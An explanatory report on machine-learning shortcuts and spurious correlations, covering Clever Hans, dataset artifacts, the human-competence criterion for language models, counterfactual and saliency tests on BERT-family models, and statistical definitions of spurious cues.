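# Machine-Discovered Cues That Humans Do Not Notice: Valid Discovery or Spurious Correlation?

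## What does it mean for a machine to use a cue that people do not notice?

Machine-learning models often rely on patterns in the data that people overlook, some of which are new knowledge and others accidents. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022), a study of how language models answer questions about a text, illustrates the difference with an imagined system that predicts patients' health. If the system relied on traces of previously unknown drug interactions, experts would accept the finding as a discovery, but they would not accept a correlation with the release dates of Marvel films. Such a correlation could easily turn up because film releases and some illnesses both cluster in certain months. On a few years of hospital records, a system that relied on it might predict as well as one that relied on the drug interactions.

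In this report, a cue is any pattern in the input that a model uses to reach its answer, whether or not a person would notice it. A valid cue carries information about what the task's designers want to measure, and continues to do so outside the data in which it was first found. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that one should not rely on. Researchers give different reasons for not relying on such a link, and those reasons do not always rule out the same cues.

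### How a classifier comes by its cues

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, for example a photograph to "cow" or "horse". Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, called labels, rather than writing rules by hand. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs agree with the labels more often. The procedure measures only that agreement, so a pattern that reduces the error becomes part of the model whether it concerns the animal, the field behind it or a smudge on the lens. Ray Choudhury and colleagues quote the linguist Tal Linzen's point that models have no access to the intentions of a dataset's designers and reproduce whatever statistical patterns the training data contain.

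To check that a model has done more than memorise its examples, developers split the data at random before training. They train the model on one part, the training set, and score it on the other, the held-out test set. This detects memorisation but not reliance on a pattern that runs through the whole collection, because a random split puts that pattern into both parts.

A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed way of scoring that lets researchers compare systems on a task. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, point out that a task has two definitions. One is a description of how the output should relate to the input; in speech recognition, the output should be a transcript of the audio. The other is the set of input–output pairs in the dataset. Researchers train and score models on these pairs, which may allow solutions that the description does not.

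*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show how a network can come to rely on such a cue. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same layout very well. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned only their positions. At least three cues distinguished the stars from the moons in the original images: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on similar images could not have shown which one the network was using.

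A rule like the one based on position is a shortcut, meaning that it scores well on the usual test but fails when conditions change. Such a change, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given, is called a distribution shift. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, for example, and Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". People find it obvious that stars and moons differ by shape, but nothing in the training images determines whether shape or position is the intended rule.

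Much of the research on language uses a task called natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "A man is frying eggs in a small kitchen", the hypothesis "Somebody is cooking" is an entailment, "The man is asleep" is a contradiction, and "The man lives alone" is neutral. A person decides by comparing the two sentences. But suppose the people who wrote a dataset's hypotheses tended to describe someone as asleep whenever they needed a contradiction. The word "asleep" would then predict the label even without the premise, and a model trained on the dataset would learn to use it. That would be a dataset artifact, a correlation created by the way someone collected or labelled the data.

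### Clever Hans

The best-known example of an unnoticed cue is older than computers. In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a forefoot. He answered some strangers even when his owner, a former mathematics teacher called von Osten, was away. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to horses, found no trickery.

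The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled experiments, reported in *Clever Hans* (1911), and found that the horse needed to see somebody who knew the answer. When Pfungst showed him number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present could see it. When Hans wore large blinders, he answered correctly in 89% of trials with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner hidden.

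Pfungst found out why by watching the questioners. After asking a question, a person bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the person's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until Hans had tapped 14 times, and Hans stopped at 14.

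Machine learning researchers later borrowed the horse's name for models that use shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that traces this use of the name, describes the cue as the questioner's facial expression. Pfungst more specifically identified the signal as the movement of the head, and a questioner could stand with his back to the horse and still get the right answer.

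The head jerk was a real cue, and with a practised questioner it rarely failed. Expert observers missed it for months, and even spectators who had learned what to look for said they had seen nothing. A distribution shift exposed it, when questioners who did not know the answer replaced those who did. Whether the cue was valid depends on the task. It was an excellent guide to when a person expects the tapping to stop, but it had no bearing on arithmetic.

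### Three ways of not noticing

Hans's observers could have seen the signal, as Pfungst eventually did, but some cues are invisible to the human eye. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers varied how strongly they compressed, sharpened or resized each picture, often too subtly for people to see, and then trained a simple classifier to recover the setting from the encoder's numbers alone. With encoders trained to match pictures to captions, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy on all three, where guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the others. Even after the researchers blanked out 95% of each image, the numbers from every caption-trained encoder held enough information to identify the camera's maker,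 out of nine, more than 20% of the time, about twice the chance rate. Such traces can also make a model better or worse at recognizing what a picture shows, depending on whether they happen to occur with the right category.

It can be hard to show that a model uses such traces. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to say which of three large collections of web images a picture came from. The network was right on 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Liu and He suspected that the network was using invisible traces, and tried to destroy them by altering colours, adding noise, blurring and shrinking the images. Accuracy never fell below 68%, so they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

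Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The collections differ in the original resolution of their pictures, and resizing everything to a common format leaves faint patterns that survive the usual corruptions. Networks in their experiments could identify the collection even from computer-generated images with no recognisable content. When they instead grouped real pictures by content, using an encoder that is fairly insensitive to resolution, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. The generated images show that resizing traces are enough for high accuracy, but not that Liu and He's network used nothing else. Grouping by content can also miss small but consistent differences. Liu and He had also found that what their network learned helped somewhat in recognising objects, so content probably contributed something. When Saleknia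 and Sabokrou displayed the pictures at their true relative sizes, two of the collections became almost trivial to tell apart by eye, so resizing had hidden from people a difference that the network could still use.

Other cues are in plain view, but people overlook them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues mention a shortcut in which a model answers a question about a passage by picking the name that occurs most often. Readers could count the names, but they have no reason to when they are reading for meaning. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. They used a method that marks the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. In some horse pictures, it marked a small tag in the lower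 left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and entrants of the competition based on these photographs had overlooked the tags for many years.

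A third group of cues appears only when many cases are compared. Ceftriaxone is a common antibiotic, and lansoprazole is a common drug against stomach acid. *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) summarises an analysis of 380,000 patients' records. In that analysis, one interval in the heart's electrical cycle was on average 12 milliseconds longer in men taking both drugs than in men taking either alone, and 9 milliseconds longer in women. No doctor could detect so small a difference in a single patient. Other drugs of lansoprazole's type showed no such effect with ceftriaxone. In laboratory tests on cells, the two drugs blocked a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells, which suggests a mechanism.

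Bai and colleagues then examined whether the interaction harmed patients. Among 31,152 hospital patients on ceftriaxone, 3.4% of those who also took lansoprazole had a dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took similar stomach drugs. The lansoprazole patients were already older and sicker, and after statistical adjustment for this the gap was 1.7 percentage points. The adjusted gap in deaths was 7.4 points, which is more than the recorded heart events can explain. Either the hospital codes missed many such events or the adjustment missed some difference between the groups. The size of the harm is uncertain because the drugs were not assigned at random. The evidence that the interaction exists is stronger, because the hospital records and laboratory results agree.

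### Unnoticed and invalid

Whether people notice a cue and whether the cue is valid are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed** | The shape of a cow, for recognising cows | The grass behind the cow |
| **Unnoticed** | The joint effect of ceftriaxone and lansoprazole, for predicting heart trouble | The source tag on horse photographs; the head jerk that stopped Clever Hans |

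The top row matters as much as the bottom one, because people also rely on cues that do not work. In Liu and He's experiment, six of the twenty participants said they had taken the presence of people in a picture as a sign that it came from one particular collection, although all three collections contain pictures of people.

The drug interaction shows that being unnoticed does not by itself disqualify a cue, but it may still be a reason for suspicion. There are two arguments for this. The first is that dataset makers remove the artifacts they can see, so the artifacts that remain in a finished benchmark will tend to be ones that people missed. Unnoticed cues in benchmarks would then be worse than average, although being unnoticed would not in itself make them bad.

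The other argument depends on where the labels come from. In natural language inference, the right answer is what a competent reader would conclude from the two sentences. A reader should therefore be able to recognize everything needed to reach it, and a cue that no reader would use seems out of place. Whether a patient's heart stops doesn't depend on how anyone reads the chart, so there is no particular reason to expect people to know in advance which signs are relevant. Ray Choudhury and colleagues nevertheless propose judging both kinds of case by whether a competent person would find the cue relevant once someone pointed it out.

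## What is the human-competence criterion, and what did its first test show?

A language model that scores well on a reading test may have answered for good reasons or bad ones. Ray Choudhury and colleagues regarded it as an open problem what the good reasons would even be, so they began with a definition. A language system has human-level competence at a task if it meets three conditions:

- correctness: it performs the task correctly;
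- relevance: it relies predominantly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant;
- consistency: it stays correct under distribution shifts that do not trouble competent speakers.

Ordinary benchmarks measure only correctness, and a model can answer correctly by using a shortcut. The consistency condition rules out many shortcuts. People who can say which of two singers is "younger" can also say which is "more junior", so a model that answers correctly only with the first wording has probably learned something about the word rather than about ages. The relevance condition concerns how the model reaches its answer, and it determines whether cues that people do not notice are acceptable.

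According to the footnote with the drug interactions and the Marvel films, a pattern also meets the relevance condition if a competent person finds it relevant only "post factum", once someone has pointed it out. A cue can therefore qualify even if nobody has used it before or been able to see it. Without this allowance, a strict reading of the condition would exclude every discovery, since people can't find a pattern relevant before they know about it.

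Other human standards are stricter. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of 287 papers, found 53 that called a correlation spurious because a human would not use it for the task. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines competence as depending only on the properties that fluent speakers use. By this definition, using a real but unknown regularity of English would make a model less competent.

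### Comparison and coreference

Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied their definition to two reading skills, comparison and coreference. Comparison includes tasks such as deciding which of two people is older. Coreference means recognizing that two expressions, such as a name and a later "he", refer to the same person or thing. They tested four sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa-large, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more text. Each model received a passage and a question, and marked where in the passage the answer began and ended. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match.

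The main tool was the counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the answer changes as it should. This was easy for comparison questions, where the researchers replaced "younger" with "older" and the correct answer became the other person.

Coreference took more work, and they edited 100 questions by hand. They illustrate the skill with a two-sentence passage: "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii." To answer the question of who was born in Hawaii, a reader must connect "He" with Obama. An edit like theirs might insert "Bruno Mars is a singer" between the two sentences, so that "He" refers to Mars and the answer changes. If a longer version named Obama five times and Mars once, a model that picks the most frequent name would answer "Barack Obama" both before and after the edit, and would get the edited version wrong.

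| Model | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited | Comparison, original | Comparison, edited | Comparison, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

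On coreference, every model did much worse after the edits. RoBERTa-large lost 21 points, and BERT-base lost more than half its score. The 100 questions were easier than most before the edits, since RoBERTa-large scored lower on the full set, at 82.1.

The comparison results look far better. Each question offers two candidates, so a model that ignored the comparison word would answer both versions the same way, and its two scores would add up to about 100. BERT-small's scores add up to 113.5, so it was barely using the word. The other four models' scores add up to 190 or more, which is hard to achieve without using it.

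But the models had seen both "younger" and "older" in training. The last column shows results for comparison words that the training questions did not contain. RoBERTa-large fell to 77.2 and BERT-base to 58.1, little better than the roughly 50 that guessing between the two candidates would give. Adding more text around the relevant sentences made little further difference. Ray Choudhury and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised particular words rather than learned to compare.

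The drop may overstate the failure, because some of the new words are not opposites of the ones they replaced. For example, "first" became "less recently", which means much the same. If the researchers counted the other candidate as correct after such a replacement, they marked right answers as wrong. They also tested only models on the edited questions, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the edits would not have troubled a person.

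### Which words did the models rely on?

The edits test the relevance condition only indirectly, through the answers. To test it more directly, Ray Choudhury and colleagues first divided the words into those that should matter and those that should not. In a comparison question, the words that should matter were the ones that express the comparison, such as "more recently". The words that should not matter were the rest of the question, excluding the names, the values to compare and the verbs. In a coreference question, the words that should matter were all the expressions in the passage that refer to the person or thing in question, such as "Barack Obama" and "He". The words that should not matter were the rest of the passage, excluding words that also appear in the question.

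They then used two methods to compute a saliency score for every word, which is meant to measure how much the word contributed to the model's answer. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a blank marker and measures how much the model's output changes. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input and moves towards the real one in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to a slight change in each word, then adds up these sensitivities.

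The alignment score is the percentage of questions in which the expected words had a higher average saliency than the other words, by a statistically significant margin. As a check, the researchers also divided the words at random, which should rarely produce a significant difference.

The two methods gave opposite results. By occlusion, larger models generally relied more on the expected words. On comparison questions, the alignment score rose from 16.3 for BERT-small to 67.0 for RoBERTa-large by occlusion, but fell from 86.3 to 33.8 by integrated gradients. The pattern for coreference was similar, with RoBERTa-large at 69.7 by occlusion and 33.3 by integrated gradients. So the best model met expectations on about two-thirds of the questions by occlusion and about one-third by integrated gradients.

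Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that integrated gradients may be a poor guide to what a model does. Occlusion's results fit better with those from the edited comparison questions, on which the larger models did well. The second is that integrated gradients may be accurate, and giving great weight to the expected words may be a bad sign. "Earlier", "first" and "older" were the most common comparison words in training, and BERT-small may have reacted strongly to them without learning how to compare. In that case, a high alignment score would reflect sensitivity to common words rather than competence.

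Later mathematical work supports distrust of integrated gradients. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a class of methods that includes integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, which is close to what occlusion and counterfactual edits do. Their theorem does not strictly cover the alignment scores, because it concerns methods whose scores add up to the total change in the output. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the size of each word's contribution but not its direction, so their scores no longer add up this way. A word that pushed the model away from its answer counted as much as one that pushed it towards the answer.

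### An unexpected cue would have failed

Whichever method one trusts, the alignment score measures only part of what the definition covers. The researchers decided in advance which words were relevant and did not ask human readers afterwards to judge anything else a model had relied on. They therefore did not test the definition's provision for discoveries, which depends entirely on that later judgment.

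Suppose writers, without realising it, tend to put a comma before a pronoun when it refers to somebody named much earlier. A model might learn this pattern and use it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A linguist might well accept the pattern as a new fact about English prose. But commas are not among the expected words, so a model that relied on them would have had a lower alignment score, just as if it had relied on an accident of the dataset.

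Even some cues that humans use would have counted against a model. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) quotes a classic test sentence: "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." If asked what caused the problem, a reader answers "the trophy" because of the word "big". If the word were "small", the answer would be "the suitcase". Yet the expected words would be only "the trophy" and "it", so "big" would be treated as a word that shouldn't matter.

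A later judgment also requires someone to identify the cue. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried to do this for coreference. They guessed that the models might pick the sentence most similar to the question and then take a name of the right type from it, such as a place for a "where" question. The best version of this rule scored 21.5 on the full set of coreference questions, against 50.9 for BERT-small, the weakest model. The models were therefore using a more successful rule, or several rules at once, but the study did not establish which, so there was no cue for a human to judge. The researchers add that people may be unable to interpret a weak model's strategy at all.

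### Later models

Later studies have asked similar questions about models newer than the long-outdated BERT family. The closest to the comparison test is *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, in which Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters each, questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They supplied no passage, but separately asked each model for the two lengths. The relevant information is the model's own estimates, so saliency scores aren't needed to check whether its choice agrees with them.

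The models often did not follow their own numbers, and would have been right more often if they had. Lehmann and colleagues identified three other influences on the choice: which item the question mentions first, which is more famous, and which tends to occur near words like "longest". Since the longest rivers are also famous, they selected questions in which every combination of these factors, and of correct and incorrect estimates, occurred equally often. Order of mention had the strongest effect. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it chose more often. For the smallest models, these surface cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did. The largest models relied more on their numbers, especially when those were accurate. Letting models reason in writing before they answered raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage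 points, although some seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to match.

These cues would be judged differently under the human-competence criterion. Someone who does not know the population of either of two cities may sensibly guess that the more famous one is larger, and would probably call fame relevant, but nobody would call the order in which the cities are mentioned relevant. Lehmann and colleagues note that relying on surface cues may be rational when a model's numbers are unreliable.

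*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) reports that language models do well on standard coreference tests but often fail after slight changes that one would expect a person to handle. Gevers and colleagues reworded a widely used set of sentences like the one about the trophy, and all the models they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, fell from 78% to 70%. Some of this drop may come from a difference in scoring. For the original sentences, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the words after the answer, and for the reworded ones, the probability it assigned to the answer itself.

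Translation changes the wording more radically. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, had a 2023 version of ChatGPT translate its own tasks between English and German or Chinese, then compared its answers to the original and translated versions. The answers matched only 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the task and the languages. Flawed translations could explain some of the mismatches, but some answers changed even when only the instruction was translated.

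More recent evidence is mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the wording of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the leading commercial models lose about as much from such alterations as open ones do. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm, however, and sometimes helped the open models. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on rules in the style of invented languages. Across three families of rules, the models' answers shifted in the direction the rules' meaning predicted, which would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised how particular words behave. Unlike BERT-base with its new comparison words, these models can apply meaning in unfamiliar material, but not reliably, since they followed the harder rules less often.

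In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) come closer to taking the step that the 2022 study left out. They used 480 puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, given the grids as numbers, solved 75.6% of the puzzles, and people shown pictures solved 73%. The models also had to state their rules in words, and the researchers judged each rule. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the idea behind the puzzle, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

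Here people did examine a model's cues after the fact, but they judged whether a rule matched the designers' intention, which is not the same as finding it relevant. In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest colours and taking the one with the second-lowest code number. This rule fits every example and gives the right answer, but it doesn't depend on which colour is in the middle.

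### What the definition leaves open

The definition does not specify what task a rule must be relevant to. Claude's rule is relevant to completing this puzzle, since it works, but not to showing a grasp of "middle". The difference is crucial for a benchmark, because a dataset artifact is always relevant to predicting the dataset's labels.

The definition also does not say which human should judge. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked 744 people in six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, to answer questions and mark the words that justified their answers. Even when all the groups gave the same answer, they marked different words. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the words that mattered most to 16 language models generally matched older annotators' choices better than younger annotators'. The consistency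 condition raises the same problem, since most English speakers could not answer a question once it was translated into German, but those who also speak German could.

The judge's answer may also depend on what the judge sees. In the imagined dataset where "asleep" predicts the label "contradiction", a person who sees the word highlighted beside a premise about a man frying eggs will probably call it relevant, because a sleeping man cannot cook. The same person would object on learning that the model gives the same answer without the premise. The definition does not specify whether the judge should see a highlighted word, a written rule or a table of how often a word appears with each label.

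"Predominantly" is equally vague. It could mean that the relevant words carry most of the weight in each answer, or that the model relies on them in most of its answers. The alignment score counts the questions in which the expected words outweigh the others on average, even if the difference is small, as long as it is statistically reliable. It therefore doesn't exactly measure either meaning. There is no agreed threshold for passing either. RoBERTa-large's 67% on comparison is a majority, but so is the 73% of o3's correct answers that came with the intended rule, and Beger and colleagues treat the remaining 27% as a serious shortfall. If the standard is the corresponding 7% for people, a model could fail while relying on relevant information most of the time.

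Some philosophers doubt that human judgment should have this role. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks competence because it works differently from people. They argue that a model that adds numbers by a method no human uses can still add, if the method works for all numbers. They also warn against treating every failure as a lack of competence. In one earlier study, people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point with the example of a child who fails a test because she misunderstands the question.

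The objection to chauvinism affects the human-competence criterion only when a model uses strange information, because the relevance condition concerns the information itself, not how the model uses it. The adding machine passes because it uses the digits, which anyone would call relevant. Millière and Rathkopf's reasoning suggests that a strange cue should count if it works generally, whatever people think of it. The consistency condition would then be enough, without asking people whether the cue is relevant.

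That would be right if one could test a model under every condition it might meet, but the test that would expose a bad cue is often unavailable. For example, the training and test pictures of horses both had the source tag, but anyone who had seen that the classifier was using the tag could have rejected it without collecting new photographs. Human judgment helps less with a cue like the combination of ceftriaxone and lansoprazole. A doctor who saw only that a model relied on the two drug names would have had little reason to accept or reject the cue before seeing the laboratory results.

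## How do language researchers define a spurious correlation?

Asking what a person would find relevant is one of the less common ways to decide whether a correlation is spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang) records the reasons 287 papers gave for objecting to such correlations. Some papers gave several reasons, and many gave them only in passing.

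| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It fails in new data (generalizability) | 126 |
| It has nothing to do with the task (relevance) | 104 |
| Relying on it does harm (harmfulness) | 80 |
| A person would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 |
| It is not causal | 12 |

The last reason is the traditional one in statistics. By that standard, the link between moonlight and tides is spurious, because both depend on the phase of the moon and lighting up the night sky would not move the sea. But the link is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that it is still useful for predicting tides.

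The most common objection to a correlation is that it fails in new data. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may rely on colour, which doesn't help it recognise pencil sketches of the same objects. But every correlation fails under some conditions, so researchers have to choose which new conditions count, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify them.

Relevance depends on how someone has set up the task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a category for the tench, a freshwater fish. One picture in that category shows an angler holding up a tench. ImageNet has no label for anglers, so only the fish counts as relevant, although the angler is just as much a part of the scene.

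A correlation can be real and stable and still do harm. Abusers target minorities, so online comments that mention minorities are abusive more often than other comments. A moderation system that uses this pattern will also flag harmless comments in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian.

Researchers who appeal to human-likeness often cite the finding that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while many image networks rely on texture, such as an animal's fur. Bell and Wang doubt that human behaviour can serve as a fixed standard. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, industrialised societies, and some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the experiments elsewhere. Nobody has a complete account of how people see, so it is often unclear what a human-like method would be. Many developers do not want a human-like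 method, because they hope to diagnose diseases better than doctors do or to avoid human prejudices. This last objection does not apply to the human-competence criterion, because people may approve a cue after a machine has found it.

### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a definition that replaces most of these judgments with a count. They argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no simple feature should give any information about the label on its own. The simple features they use are mostly single words, so every word should appear equally often with each label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and they count any departure from it in a dataset as a spurious correlation, whatever the word.

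The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but not in "an amazing waste of two hours". A competent speaker knows this and would not judge a review by that word alone.

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show how people's habits create such correlations. Suppose someone is collecting positive and negative film reviews from a source in which "amazing" appears equally often in both. Whenever a negative review contains the word, the collector rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. The rejections stand for any habit that makes a combination of word and label rarer than it should be, such as seldom thinking of "amazing" when writing a complaint.

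Suppose that the collector draws 200 reviews containing the word, 100 of each kind. All 100 positive ones go into the dataset, but only 100(1 − *r*) of the negative ones do. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" is therefore

p(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With no rejections, the share is one half. If the collector rejects a fifth of the negative reviews (*r* = 0.2), the share is 100/180, or 0.556. If the collector rejects all of them, it rises to 1. Gathering more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to one half.

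To find such words in a real dataset, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share, *p̂*, with one half, taking into account the number of times the word occurs, *n*:

z = (*p̂* − ½) / √(¼ / *n*) = 2√*n* (*p̂* − ½)

The z-score measures how far the share lies from one half, in units of the variation that chance would produce. A score above 2 is unusual for any one word, but in a dataset with thousands of words, many will exceed it by chance. For a vocabulary of 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues divided an already strict 1% risk of a false alarm by 28,000, which puts the threshold at about 5.

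With *r* = 0.2, a word that occurs 100 times has an expected z-score of about 1.1. The score rises to 3.5 at 1,000 occurrences and 5.6 at 2,500, which is over the threshold. In Gardner and colleagues' model, the share stays the same as the dataset grows and only becomes easier to distinguish from one half, although they write that larger datasets deviate further from competency problems. In a very large dataset, a word can therefore cross the threshold and still be almost useless for predicting the label. With *r* = 0.02, the share is only 50.5%, but about 240,000 occurrences would be enough to cross it.

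The share also varies by chance from dataset to dataset, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which in this model equals (1 − *r*) / ((2 − *r*)²*n*). The formula printed in *Competency Problems* squares the whole fraction before dividing by *n*, apparently by mistake, which would halve the typical variation for *r* = 0.2. The test does not use that formula. With the standard variance, the share at 2,500 occurrences typically varies by about one percentage point, so a word with *r* = 0.2 would cross the threshold a little over 70% of the time.

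### What the test found

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a widely used dataset for natural language inference with about 549,000 training examples. Its premises describe photographs, and paid workers wrote the hypotheses. Since SNLI has three labels, the expected share of each is one third.

Earlier researchers had looked for words whose examples were split most unevenly between labels, such as "nobody". Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label, which gives a z-score of about 68. The test also picked out many common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. "There" had the highest score for "entailment", and "for" and "to" had the highest scores for "neutral", probably because they often introduce a purpose.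 If the premise is that a man is cooking, the hypothesis that he is cooking for his wife may or may not be true.

To test whether models pick up these leanings, Gardner and colleagues took ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, and gave it pairs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a similar test on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues concede that a model may treat a lone word differently from the same word in a sentence. The averages also mix extreme words with mild ones, so they do not show that a leaning as slight as that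 of "to" has much effect by itself.

The definition also matters to people who build datasets. One way to repair a biased dataset is to change a few words in each example and relabel it. Gardner and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions about the independence of words and edits, this works if the edits change the label half the time. Words left in place would keep their old bias if the edits never changed the label, and would become biased toward the opposite label if the edits always changed it. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the edits changed the label 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost every word's correlation with the label was then within the range expected by chance. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the words predicted the labels about as well as before.

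### Is "amazing" a spurious cue?

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" predicts a positive verdict in real film reviews. A studio that wants to count favourable reviews should let its model use the word. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model understands how people express opinions needs a test in which "amazing" appears as often in complaints as in praise. Otherwise, the model can score well without accounting for how the rest of the sentence affects the word's meaning. The definition is therefore a rule for measuring understanding, and is not a good guide to which cues are useful for prediction.

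Some reviewers end with a score, such as "8/10", which is an even more reliable cue and raises the same issue. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) inverted the scores in 100 reviews, so that an 8 became a 2, and a model changed its verdict on 34 of them. Any human reader would use the score too, and it would remain informative in reviews from almost any source. Pezeshkpour and colleagues still call it an artifact because they take the task to be working out the writer's opinion from the prose.

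Researchers who adopt a strict definition also make exceptions to it. Gardner and colleagues ran their test on phrases such as "ate spaghetti with forks", where the task is to decide whether "with forks" belongs to "ate" or to "spaghetti". The simple feature was the combination of verb and preposition. "Have" followed by "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly, since in a phrase like "have plenty of time", "of time" belongs to "plenty". In a footnote, they decline to call this an artifact because English grammar almost entirely determines the answer. The exception is sensible, but someone still has to decide which correlations are explained by the language itself.

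The same thing happens in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which defines a spurious correlation as any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label. This definition would include every word of praise in a film review, but *UNMASK* exempts such words because they are what the task measures. It contrasts them with negation in natural language inference, which it regards as logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another.

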